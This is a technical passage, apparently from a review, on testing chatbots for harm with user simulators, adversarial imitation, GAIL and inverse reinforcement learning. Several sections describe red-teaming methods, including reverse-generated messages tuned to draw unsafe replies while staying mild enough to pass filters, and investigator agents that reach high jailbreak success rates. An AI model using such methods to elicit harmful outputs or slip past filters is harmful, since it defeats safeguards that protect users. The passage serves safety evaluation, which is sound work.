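Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, measures how well a model predicts what real users write. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. On conversations from users who were not in its training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3, while the best of the small assistants told to act as users had 16.1. On a different collection of conversations, the figures were 7.4 and 20.8.

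UserLM-8b's conversations also looked more like those of people. A commercial detector of machine-written text scored its opening messages as 80 percent human on average, compared with 90 percent for real users and 3 percent for GPT‑4o acting as a user. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. UserLM-8b stayed in its role as the user 94 percent of the time, while GPT‑4o did so only 39 percent of the time and otherwise tried to answer the question it had just asked.

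Naous and colleagues then had the simulators bring coding and mathematics problems to a GPT‑4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 percent when GPT‑4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. The team infers that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. That probably explains part of the gap, but UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the original task far more often than GPT‑4o did, and an assistant can fail because its user explained the problem badly.

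Later results support this doubt. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tested simulators on 2,000 tasks, with four conversations for each. They counted a conversation as valid if it was free of obvious faults such as copying out the task, ended properly, conveyed at least 80 percent of the task, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. They also built a new simulator, UserLM-2.0, which they trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for conveying the task and, as in GAIL, for fooling a discriminator.

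| Simulated user | Task conveyed | Looked human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to act as a user | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b, imitation | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 after imitation only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 after both stages | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The imitation-trained simulators sound much more like people than a far stronger assistant does, but they wander off the task or stop too early. Reinforcement learning mostly fixed these problems. Its effect on realism is less clear, because only one of the three detectors scored UserLM-2.0 as more human afterward. On the strictest detector, a discriminator trained separately on each simulator, UserLM-2.0's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 percent.

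Simulated users may not need to sound human for every purpose. *SimulatorArena* (2025) prompted assistants with profiles of the users they were to play, and compared the results with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. Its best simulators reached a rank correlation of more than 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it does with real people. The equivalent test for safety would be whether a simulated user draws the same harmful replies from a chatbot as real users do.

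Neither Naous and colleagues nor Gul and colleagues measured harm. Some recent studies have used simulated users to look for it, but built those users differently. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 5 to play people with assigned personalities and hidden adversarial goals, in conversations of up to six turns. The team chose this model from six candidates after five of its own experts rated how realistic each one was. *SimAI* (2026) simulated vulnerable users with psychological network models and found harmful advice, flattery and replies that endorsed delusions. These studies show that simulated users can expose harm over several turns, but we don't yet know whether users trained by imitation would expose more harm or different kinds.

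### Working backwards from a bad reply

A user simulator converses with the chatbot and may or may not elicit a harmful reply. In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) instead started from the reply and trained a model to write the message that would have come before it.

Zhang and colleagues took 38,472 of the paid workers' messages from Xu and colleagues' Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset and sent each one to three chatbots, Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2, sampling ten replies from each. Two classifiers judged the replies, and a reply counted as unsafe if either flagged it. The team kept the 14,302 messages that drew unsafe replies at least half the time from all three chatbots. It then trained a model on most of them with the usual loss, but with the parts swapped. For a reply r and a message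 c made of tokens c₁ to cₙ, the model minimises

−(1/n) · [log P(c₁ | r) + log P(c₂ | r, c₁) + … + log P(cₙ | r, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)]

Given replies the chatbots had produced, the model wrote 42,906 new messages. Just over half of them (22,069) passed the same test on all three chatbots.

A likely message is not always an effective one, though. "Hello" might come before 5 percent of all insults, but if it also comes before 5 percent of all replies, it does nothing to cause insults. Suppose "This is the third time I've asked" comes before 2 percent of insults and only 0.2 percent of all replies. By Bayes' rule,

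P(r | c) = P(r) · P(c | r) / P(c)

so this message makes an insult ten times as likely as it is on average. Zhang and colleagues built this ratio into the way their model picks words. They also trained a second reverse model on toxic messages only, and steered the first one away from words that the second preferred:

P̃ ∝ P_rev · (P_rev / P_toxic)^α · (P_rev / P_plain)^β

Here P_rev is the reverse model's probability for the next word, P_toxic is the toxic model's, and P_plain is that of an ordinary language model that ignores the reply. With α and β both set to 2, the messages' average toxicity score fell from 0.44 to 0.37, while the share of replies that were unsafe rose from 63 to 72 percent. The messages also became less fluent. Milder messages are valuable because a filter on users' messages is less likely to stop them and an ordinary customer is more likely to send one. A message's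 toxicity also did not always predict whether it would draw an unsafe reply. Messages in the insult category were more toxic than threats, but drew unsafe replies less often from all three chatbots.

The final collection, BAD+, has 122,692 messages in 12 categories, and they draw unsafe replies from the three chatbots 78 to 83 percent of the time. The rates are high partly because the team kept only messages that had already done well at drawing such replies. They also depend on the classifiers, whose judgments of the replies were right 86 percent of the time when the team checked 100 examples by hand. The three chatbots are small by today's standards and had little of the safety training that current ones receive, so the rates are weak evidence of how a chatbot released now would respond.

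### What the demonstrations leave out

A tester trained by imitation mainly finds the kinds of fault that its demonstrations contain. In the first round of BAD+, medical messages made up only 0.4 percent of the collection, partly because the training data had so few of them and partly because they drew unsafe replies less often. Starting from replies to medical messages raised the medical share of new messages to 5 percent, and adding the category's name to the input raised it to 19 percent. This works well, but someone has to identify the category first.

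Working from replies loosens the limit somewhat. Zhang and colleagues trained one reverse model only on messages that attack people's identity, then gave it replies from other categories. It wrote messages in more categories than a model that was trained on the same messages but wrote without being given a reply, as Perez and colleagues' attacker models did. The variety came from the replies, so a tester would still need examples of the bad replies to look for.

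A more recent experiment suggests that the choice of recordings can matter a lot. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an attacker to reconstruct WildChat users' prompts from a target model's replies. On 50 harmful requests, imitation alone succeeded 42 percent of the time, and further training that favoured the more effective prompts raised this to 98 percent. WildChat may include prompts from people trying to get round a chatbot's restrictions, so the team repeated the experiment with conversations written entirely by machines. After the further training, the new attacker did as well as the first against the model it had trained on. But its prompts never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while those of the first attacker succeeded 26 percent of the time. We would expect this result if the first attacker had learned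 some of the users' own tricks, though the two collections differ in other ways, and 26 percent of 50 requests is only 13 successes.

This is a problem when using current user simulators to look for harm. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 only on the part of WildChat that its creators had marked as non-toxic, so it had little chance to learn how abusive users behave. A chatbot like Grok, which by xAI's account took its tone from the posts it was answering, could seem harmless when talking to it. Developers who have recordings of their own customers would do better to include conversations with angry customers in the training data.

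## Training a chatbot against a discriminator

Behavioural cloning trains a model only on words that people wrote, so the model gets no feedback on its own replies. Adversarial learning adds this feedback by training the model to raise D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the model's reply.

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to open-ended conversation. Some of the same researchers had earlier rewarded a chatbot for three properties chosen by hand, including coherence, but they came to think that no such list could cover everything that makes a reply good. They based their new reward on the Turing test, in which a person exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. The discriminator takes the place of that person.

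### The two models

The generator is the policy. Li and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, an older design than current chatbots use, to read the last two utterances of a conversation and write the reply one word at a time. They first trained it by behavioural cloning on OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.

The discriminator also takes the conversation and the reply as input. One network turns each utterance into a list of numbers, a second combines these lists into a summary of the whole exchange, and a classifier computes D from the summary. The team trained the discriminator before adversarial training began too, teaching it to tell recorded replies from the generator's.

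Training then alternated between five discriminator updates and one generator update, which used D as the reward. For each discriminator update, the program picked a recorded conversation and had the generator write its own reply. The recorded reply served as the human example and the generator's reply as the machine example.

### Why the insult gets the highest score

We can work out what an ideal discriminator would do in the refund example. Suppose it sees 100 replies from the human staff and 100 from the chatbot. The staff wrote 60 helpful replies and the chatbot wrote 50, so 60 of the 110 helpful replies are human, or 55 percent. In general,

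D = human probability / (human probability + chatbot probability)

| Reply | Human staff | Chatbot | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Insult | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The insult scores highest because the staff insult customers nearly twice as often as the chatbot does, which makes an insult good evidence that a human is writing. The curt reply scores lowest, below nonsense, because the chatbot uses it more often than the staff do.

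These scores depend on the ratio between the two columns, not on the content of the replies. If the staff insulted only 3 percent of customers and gave the helpful reply to 66 percent, D for the insult would be 0.03 / 0.08, or 0.38, the lowest of the four scores. A tester would therefore be wrong to read D as a measure of harm or of its absence.

Even this ideal discriminator is right at most 57 percent of the time, by guessing "human" for the helpful reply and the insult and "machine" for the curt one. The staff's and the chatbot's replies are too similar for anyone to do better from a single reply.

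### Turning scores into training

When adversarial learning produces images, the training algorithm can work backwards from the discriminator's score to calculate how each pixel should change. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Li and colleagues instead used a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that samples a reply and makes it more or less probable depending on its reward.

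The generator's goal is to maximise J, the average D of the replies it writes. For a sampled reply y to a conversation x, the update follows

∇J ≈ [D(x, y) − b] · ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the quantity after it grows fastest. Moving along ∇ log π(y | x) therefore makes the reply y more probable. The bracket sets how far to move and whether to move along this direction or against it. The team used a separate network to estimate the baseline b, which is the reward that the generator would normally get in this conversation. Replies with a reward above b become more probable, and the others become less so. Without a baseline, the updates would still be right on average but much noisier.

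In the refund example, the chatbot's average D is

0.50 · 0.545 + 0.44 · 0.405 + 0.05 · 0.643 + 0.01 · 0.500 = 0.488

With this baseline, the bracket is +0.155 for the insult, +0.057 for the helpful reply, +0.012 for nonsense and −0.083 for the curt reply. Each time the chatbot insults the customer, training reinforces the insult nearly three times as strongly as it would a helpful reply. The chatbot gives the helpful reply ten times as often as the insult, so at first most of the probability that the curt reply loses goes to the helpful one. But the insult also becomes more common, and it keeps its advantage as long as the chatbot uses it less than the staff do.

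If training succeeds completely, the chatbot insults 9 percent of customers, just as the staff do. The two columns of the table are then identical, and D is 0.5 for every reply. The baseline is also 0.5, so the bracket is zero and the updates stop. The discriminator now gives an apology, an insult and a string of nonsense the same score, so its scores carry no information. Real training never gets quite this far, but the closer it gets, the more the remaining differences in D reflect the discriminator's own errors.

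As the policy gets better at imitating the people in the recordings, a tester can therefore learn less from the discriminator that trained it.

### Rewards for single words

The formula above gives every word in a reply the same reward. Li and colleagues show why this is a problem with the question "what's your name", to which a human replied "I am John" and the generator replied "I don't know". The generator's reply deserves a low score because of "don't" and "know", but its first word is fine, since the human reply also starts with "I".

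To solve this, the team estimated a reward for each partial reply. After the generator writes "I", it finishes the sentence five times, sampling different words each time. The discriminator scores the five complete replies, and their average D becomes the reward for "I". The program repeats this for "I don't" and each longer partial reply. If most ways of finishing "I" look human but most ways of finishing "I don't" do not, the average drops when "don't" is added, so that word gets the lower reward. Each word also gets its own baseline.

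The five-completion method takes a lot of computation. A 20-word reply needs 100 extra replies, and a batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor, so the team spread the work over eight. They also tried training the discriminator to score unfinished replies directly, which was much faster but made it less accurate. The five-completion method gave better results when time allowed.

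The same technique could show a tester where a reply starts to go wrong, though Li and colleagues did not try this. If the tester averages a judge's harm scores instead of D, a sudden rise in the average after a certain word marks the point where harmful endings become likely.

### Why training collapsed without human replies

When the generator learned only from the discriminator's scores, training became unstable. The generator's perplexity on human text rose sharply after a few hours, even though it had started from a model that already wrote passable dialogue.

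Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback that can mark replies as bad without giving the generator an example of a good one. If the generator happens to get worse over a few batches, the discriminator recognises nearly all its replies as machine-written and gives them low scores. The generator would then have to find a good reply by chance, which is very unlikely because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 3 × 10^21 five-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense.

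To remedy this, the team mixed the recorded human replies back into the generator's training. After each update on the generator's own reply, they updated it on the human reply to the same conversation, with the reward fixed at 1. This second update makes the human reply more probable, which is the same as behavioural cloning, so the final method alternates between adversarial updates and cloning. The team also tried using the discriminator to score the human replies and training only on those that scored above the baseline.

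The adversarial method doesn't replace cloning, so the chatbot learns harmful replies from both. Cloning copies the staff's insults directly, and the discriminator rewards the generator for any insults it still uses less often than the staff do.

### How good the replies were

Li and colleagues asked people to compare their chatbot's replies with an earlier system's on 200 messages, with three judges for each message. The earlier system generated many candidate replies and ranked higher those from which one could guess the original message, which discourages "I don't know". The judges preferred the adversarial chatbot's reply in 62 percent of cases and the earlier system's in 18 percent, and called the rest a tie. When they read three-turn conversations that each chatbot had held with a copy of itself, the figures were 72 and 10 percent.

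These margins are large, but they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training because the comparison was not with plain behavioural cloning. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke later reran the method on film dialogues and had people score the replies from 0 to 2. The adversarial chatbot averaged 0.39, and one trained by behavioural cloning averaged 0.40. They used different data and were testing a rival method of their own, but their result makes the original advantage look less certain.

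Li and colleagues also built an automatic version of the Turing test. They trained an evaluator, a classifier separate from the discriminator used to train the chatbot, to tell the chatbot's replies from human ones, and measured how often it was wrong on new examples. If a chatbot wrote exactly as people do, the evaluator would be wrong half the time.

| Chatbot | Fooled the evaluator | Told apart from random human replies |
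|---|---|---|
| Cloned, choosing the most probable word | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Cloned, sampling words at random | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Earlier system used in the human comparison | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Variant that penalises common replies | 9.0% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 8.0% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial, a reward for each word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Replies sampled at random from a cloned model fooled the evaluator 37 percent of the time, far more often than those of the best adversarial model. But the team found many of the sampled replies incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. When asked "how long have you had this falling sickness?", the sampling chatbot answered that "everything you did was totally untrue", while the best adversarial model answered "A few months, I guess."

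The last column of the table shows the team's check for this problem, a classifier trained to distinguish a chatbot's replies from human replies taken at random from other conversations. If a chatbot's replies fit the conversation, the two should be easy to tell apart. The classifier was right only 68 percent of the time for the sampling chatbot, compared with about 95 percent for the adversarial models. The sampled replies had looked human partly because they were as varied as human replies, and the evaluator was poor at detecting that they didn't fit.

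The incoherent replies are a reason not to use sampling when running a chatbot, but a weaker reason when testing one, because testers would miss the rare replies if the chatbot always chose the most probable words.

### Checking the evaluator on cases with known answers

An evaluator can also have a high error rate because it is bad at its job. One that guesses at random would be wrong half the time, and every chatbot would appear to pass the test. Li and colleagues therefore set up four tasks for which they knew how often a perfect evaluator would be wrong:

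| Replies labelled "human" | Replies labelled "machine" | Correct error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | Other human replies | 50% |
| Machine replies | Other machine replies | 50% |
| Human replies | Random utterances | 0% |
| Human replies | The utterance that came just after the human reply | 0% |

In the first two tasks there is no difference to find, so an evaluator that does better than chance has learned an accidental pattern in the data. The fourth task is the hardest, because the wrong utterance comes from the same conversation and is about the same subject.

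The team averaged how far each evaluator's error rate was from the correct one. A simple classifier that only counted words was off by 23 percentage points, the evaluator used for the results above by 19, and a more elaborate one by 15. The 19-point error is much larger than the gap between the best adversarial model and its closest rival, excluding sampling, which is less than one point. The evaluator may still rank chatbots correctly, since its mistakes could affect them all alike, but the human judgments are much stronger evidence. The adversarial models also had an advantage on this test because their training rewarded something very similar.

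Testers could borrow the idea of known-answer checks to evaluate a judge of harm. The judge should find no difference between two random halves of the same set of replies, because any difference it finds there is noise. It should also be able to tell labelled insults from polite replies, or it is no use for the test.

### The general method and its entropy term

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had already given adversarial imitation a general form, known as GAIL. It applies to any task that consists of states and actions. Their paper uses D for the probability that an action is the machine's. With D as the probability that it is human, the objective is

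min over π, max over D: E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + E_human[log D(s, a)] − λH(π)

E_π averages over the states and actions that occur when the policy acts, and E_human averages over those in the demonstrations. The first two terms are high when the discriminator gives the policy's actions a D near 0 and the human actions a D near 1. Training the discriminator raises their sum, and training the policy lowers it.

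If the policy matches the humans exactly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 every time, which makes the sum 2 · log 0.5, or about −1.386. Any mismatch allows a higher sum. In the refund example, the ideal discriminator reaches −1.363, which is only slightly higher because the chatbot and the staff are so similar. Apart from constants, the ideal discriminator's sum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

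GAIL addresses the compounding errors of behavioural cloning by comparing the states that the policy reaches, as well as its actions, with those in the recordings. If the policy's conversations drift into situations that are rare in the recordings, the discriminator can detect this, and the policy loses reward for the earlier actions that led there. Li and colleagues' dialogue method has only part of this benefit. Their generator always answered a conversation from the recordings, and its reward depended on that one reply, so the training did not penalise drift over several turns. Using GAIL over whole conversations would require a person or simulated user to answer the chatbot throughout its training.

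Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid figure run. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On the humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got past 60 percent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a task called Reacher. None of the tasks involved language, and each had a true score for checking the result, whereas conversation has no such score.

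The last term in the objective contains the policy's entropy,

H(π) = E_π[−log π(a | s)]

which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and zero when it always does the same thing. For a single reply in the refund example it is 0.90 for the chatbot and 0.93 for the staff. A chatbot that always gave the helpful reply would have an entropy of zero. The number λ sets how much the training values variety. Ho and Ermon set it to zero for every task except Reacher, where a value of 0.001 helped slightly.

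Variety matters more in conversation. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke point out that nothing in the 2017 dialogue method stops the generator from settling on one vague reply, or even on the same ungrammatical sentence whatever the user writes. Their model DG-AIL is the 2017 method with the entropy term added and λ set to 0.01. When the generator picks a word a, the update replaces that word's estimated score Q(s, a) with

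Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the second part is a bonus that is larger for less likely words. A word with a probability of one half gets an extra 0.007, and one with a probability of one in a thousand gets 0.069. Human raters scored DG-AIL higher than the version without the bonus.

An entropy term should also help a tester, because a policy that has collapsed onto a few replies is unlikely to produce a rare harmful one. But the bonus depends only on how unlikely a word is, so it favors rare nonsense as much as rare insults. A large λ would make both more common than they are in the recordings, so the policy's output would no longer reflect how often people say such things.

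### Making problem conversations on purpose

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) addressed a problem closer to a tester's in *Unsupervised Dialogue Spectrum Generation for Log Dialogue Ranking*. A developer with thousands of logged conversations wants to read the bad ones first, but training a classifier to find them usually takes many labelled examples. The team generated artificial bad conversations using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator and discriminator trained against each other.

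The chatbot was a restaurant finder, and the generator was a simulated user that talked to it. The team first trained the simulated user on about 38,000 conversations covering many subjects. It learned to write English but not how to use this bot, so its conversations with the bot went wrong at once. They then trained it adversarially to make only the first turn resemble that of a normal conversation, then the first two turns, and so on. Their examples of normal conversations were just 100 conversations between the bot and a rule-based user program.

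At each stage, the team let the simulated user continue conversations past the point where its training stopped. These conversations began normally and then went off course. After the first stage, the simulated user asked to book a table, gave Boston as the part of town, and then said "part is going up in colorado". After the ninth stage, it asked for a European restaurant in the centre and took down the address. The team collected the conversations from every stage, labelled them all as problematic, and trained a ranker to distinguish them from the 100 normal ones.

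They tested the ranker on 400 real conversations between the bot and paid workers. Half were problematic, meaning the worker hadn't found a suitable restaurant or had noticed an unnatural turn. The table gives the share of problematic conversations among those each ranker placed highest.

| How the ranker got its problem examples | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, adversarial training in stages | 89% | 86% | 77% | 71% |
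| Simulated user, cloning in stages | 84% | 84% | 76% | 70% |
| Simulated user with general training only | 91% | 76% | 68% | 61% |
| Real conversations labelled by people | 85% | 87% | 83% | 77% |

The adversarial ranker used no human labels but did about as well in the top 50 as one trained on 2,000 labelled conversations, half of them problematic. The staged training accounts for most of this result, since staged training with plain cloning did nearly as well. The adversarial part added between about half a point and five points.

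As with a judge's flags, these percentages would be much lower if problems were rare. The adversarial ranker's top 50 contained about 43 of the 200 problematic conversations and 7 of the 200 normal ones. If only 1 percent of conversations were problematic and the ranker used the same cut-off, about 6 percent of the conversations above it would be problematic, which is still six times the share in a random sample.

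The ranker scored how well each utterance followed from the one before and how much the conversation repeated itself, not whether a reply was harmful. An insult can follow naturally from an angry message, so a ranker like this could easily place it among the normal conversations. Letting an imitator go wrong at a chosen turn might also help find harmful replies, but a tester would need a way to judge harm to pick out the useful results.

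### The record against plain imitation

Around 2017, researchers published many adversarial methods for generating text and mostly reported better text than plain likelihood training, the method used in behavioural cloning. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* that these comparisons were unfair because most measured the quality of the text but not its variety. A model can improve its quality by giving up variety, and lowering a cloned model's temperature has the same effect.

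One common test used artificial text from a known network, so that researchers could compute how probable each generated sentence was under that network. Four published adversarial systems scored between 6.91 and 8.74 on this test, where lower scores are better. A model trained by plain likelihood did worse than all four at its normal temperature, scoring 9.40, but better than all four at a temperature of 0.4, scoring 5.50. Near zero it scored 4.58 but wrote the same sentence over and over, so a measure of quality means little on its own.

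Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against variety. On both artificial text and news articles, likelihood training beat the adversarial methods trained by reinforcement learning at every level of variety. To give the adversarial methods a good chance, the team built a system that combined improvements from several papers and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the likelihood-only model. The best configurations had long likelihood training first and then made very small adversarial updates, so they stayed close to the likelihood-only model. During training, variety dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial updates began.

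The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' evaluator results. They compared a cloned chatbot that always chose the most probable word with one that sampled at full randomness, but tested no settings in between. Sampling at a moderate temperature might have kept much of the variety and removed most of the nonsense.

The loss of variety is a more serious problem for a tester, who studies the policy to find rare replies, than for a developer, who may be happy to see odd ones disappear. However, these experiments are limited evidence, because the models were small and wrote free-standing text rather than replies.

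### Adversarial distillation

Since 2025, researchers have returned to this method, using large language models as both the chatbot and the discriminator and training the chatbot to imitate another chatbot instead of humans. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) applies it to distillation, training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Companies often sell access to a model's replies without revealing the probabilities behind them. The usual approach is then to collect the teacher's replies and train the student to clone them. Ye et al. added a discriminator that learned to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and trained the student to raise the score the discriminator gave its replies.

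Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT‑5‑Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT‑4o scored the results on 500 other prompts:

| Student | Before training | Cloning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
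| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher scored 51.7. On three other collections of prompts, cloning helped the students little and sometimes made them worse, while adversarial training improved every student. When people compared replies from three of the students, they preferred the adversarially trained version more than half the time in almost every comparison.

The team's other experiments suggest why the method works better now. As in 2017, both models needed some training before they were trained against each other. Without this step for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly worse than cloning. Both models now also start from a capable language model, so the student's first replies are already close to the teacher's and the discriminator can learn from subtle differences. In 2017, a generator that began producing bad replies had almost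 no chance of finding a good one by luck.

The discriminator also has to keep learning. When the team froze it and trained the student against it, the student began to exploit its errors after about 300 steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept updating, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A fixed discriminator is therefore reliable only for replies like those it was trained on, which matters when using one to search for high-scoring replies.

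The objection of Caccia and colleagues may still apply to these results, because the main scores measure quality at a single temperature. In a small simulation, the adversarial student concentrated on the teacher's outputs that it could reproduce well, while the cloned student tried to cover them all. Concentrating on those outputs is good for a product, but it makes the adversarial student a poor guide to what the teacher says once in ten thousand replies. A tester who wanted to study such rare replies through a copy would do better with the cloned student.

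Developers have also begun to use the method on simulated users, as in the second training stage of UserLM‑2.0.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on Ye and colleagues' method and works out what the ideal discriminator's score is. For a reply y to a prompt x it is

log(teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y) + c(x)

The first part follows the same rule as D in the refund example. With the staff as the teacher and the chatbot as the student, the first part is 0.59 for the insult, 0.18 for the helpful reply, 0 for nonsense and −0.38 for the curt reply. The replies the student most underuses compared with the teacher still score highest, whatever their content.

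The second part, c(x), is a constant that can differ between prompts. It arises because this kind of discriminator is trained only on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so, like the judge that Ganguli and colleagues trained on comparisons, it learns only the differences between their scores. A tester can therefore use the scores to rank replies to the same customer message. But if an insult to one customer scores 3 and an insult to another scores 1, the difference may come entirely from the constants.

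## Inferring a reward from conversations

A discriminator's scores depend on both the chatbot and the people in the recordings, and they become uninformative once the chatbot matches those people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward that depends only on the people. If it succeeds, the reward remains informative after training, and a tester can use it to score replies from any chatbot. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar named an IRL method, guided cost learning, as the next step after their study of adversarial imitation.

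### From behaviour to reward

To infer a reward from what people do, we need an assumption about how they act on their rewards. If we assume they always choose the reply with the highest reward, then the four different replies that staff gave to the same message in the refund example must all share the highest reward. We could not then use the reward to rank those replies.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that people favour replies with high rewards but don't always choose the best one. Formally, their policy p maximises its average reward plus its entropy, the same measure of variety that GAIL uses:

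Σ p(y) · r(y) − Σ p(y) · log p(y)

The sums run over all possible replies y, and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another makes no difference, so the derivative r(y) − log p(y) − 1 has the same value for every reply. This means that log p(y) is r(y) minus a constant, which gives

p(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(y))

Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Replies with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a reply about 2.7 times as likely. People can still choose badly under this model, but the probability of a choice falls exponentially as its reward falls.

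Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded replies as probable as possible. If the reward function can score each reply separately, the best fit matches the recorded frequencies exactly. The fitted reward for each reply is then the logarithm of its frequency, up to a constant.

| Reply | Human staff | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.60 | ln 0.60 = −0.51 |
| Curt | 0.30 | ln 0.30 = −1.20 |
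| Insult | 0.09 | ln 0.09 = −2.41 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 |

These rewards rank replies by how often the staff gave them, regardless of harm. The insult scores higher than the harmless nonsense, and its score is closer to the helpful reply's than to the nonsense's. A useful but unusual reply, such as a warning that a refund email is a scam, would score low because the staff rarely had reason to write it.

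A model trained by behavioural cloning assigns each reply a probability, and the logarithm of that probability is already a reward of this kind, with Z equal to 1. IRL therefore adds nothing in principle for single replies with an unrestricted reward function. It can help if the reward function is restricted to a few properties that also matter in other situations, or if the reward function generalises better than a cloned policy.

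### Estimating the sum over all replies

Z is easy to compute for four replies, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^86 replies of 20 words, and every conversation has its own Z. A language model avoids this sum by choosing one token at a time, adding up only the scores of the tokens in its vocabulary at each step. This doesn't work for a reward that scores whole replies. The first applications of maximum-entropy IRL computed Z exactly, which is feasible only for small problems.

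Training doesn't need Z itself so much as the predictions that depend on it. To make the recordings more probable, the algorithm changes each reply's reward in proportion to

share of y in the recordings − exp(r(y)) / Z

The first term raises the reward of what people did, and the second lowers the reward of what the current rewards predict. To estimate the second term, the algorithm can sample replies from a policy q whose probabilities it knows, such as the chatbot's, and correct for the difference between q and the prediction. This is importance sampling. Each sampled reply gets the weight

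w(y) = exp(r(y)) / q(y)

The average weight is an estimate of Z, and a reply's share of the total weight is an estimate of its predicted probability.

Suppose the reward starts at zero for all four replies to the refund message, so the model predicts each of them 25 percent of the time. In 100 replies from the chatbot, we expect 50 copies of the helpful reply, with a weight of 2 each, and one copy of the nonsense reply, with a weight of 100. Each of the four replies has a total weight of 100, which is 25 percent of the overall weight and matches the model's prediction.

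| Reply | Human staff | Chatbot | Weight of each sample | Change with weights | Change without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.0 | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.3 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Insult | 0.09 | 0.05 | 20 | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | −0.24 | 0 |

Without the weights, the first training step raises the reward of the insult because the staff use it more often than the chatbot does. If training continues without dividing by q, each reply's reward settles at the logarithm of the ratio of the staff's probability to the chatbot's, which ranks the insult highest, as the discriminator did. Dividing by q makes the reward reflect the staff's own behaviour instead of a comparison with the chatbot.

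### Guided cost learning

Weighting gives the right estimate of Z on average, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. A sample of 100 replies from the chatbot has a 37 percent chance of containing no nonsense, and the estimate then leaves out about a quarter of Z. Longer replies make this much worse. Suppose the policy gave each token of one ten-token reply a probability of 0.3 and each token of another a probability of 0.1. If the two replies have the same reward, the second has a weight about 59,000 times as large.

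Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, reduced this problem by training the sampling policy along with the reward. They worked with robots and learned a cost, which is the negative of a reward. For a chatbot, the procedure would be:

1. Start with a policy, for example one cloned from the recordings.
2. Sample replies from the policy and add them to the samples from earlier rounds.
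3. Take a batch of recorded replies and a batch of samples, and add the recorded replies to the samples as well.
4. Weight the samples and update the reward.
5. Update the policy to increase its average reward plus its entropy, without letting it change much in one round.
6. Go back to step 2.

The policy update in step 5 moves q towards exp(r) / Z. If q reaches that distribution, every sample has the same weight and the estimate of Z has no error. The policy guides sampling towards the replies that matter most for the next reward update.

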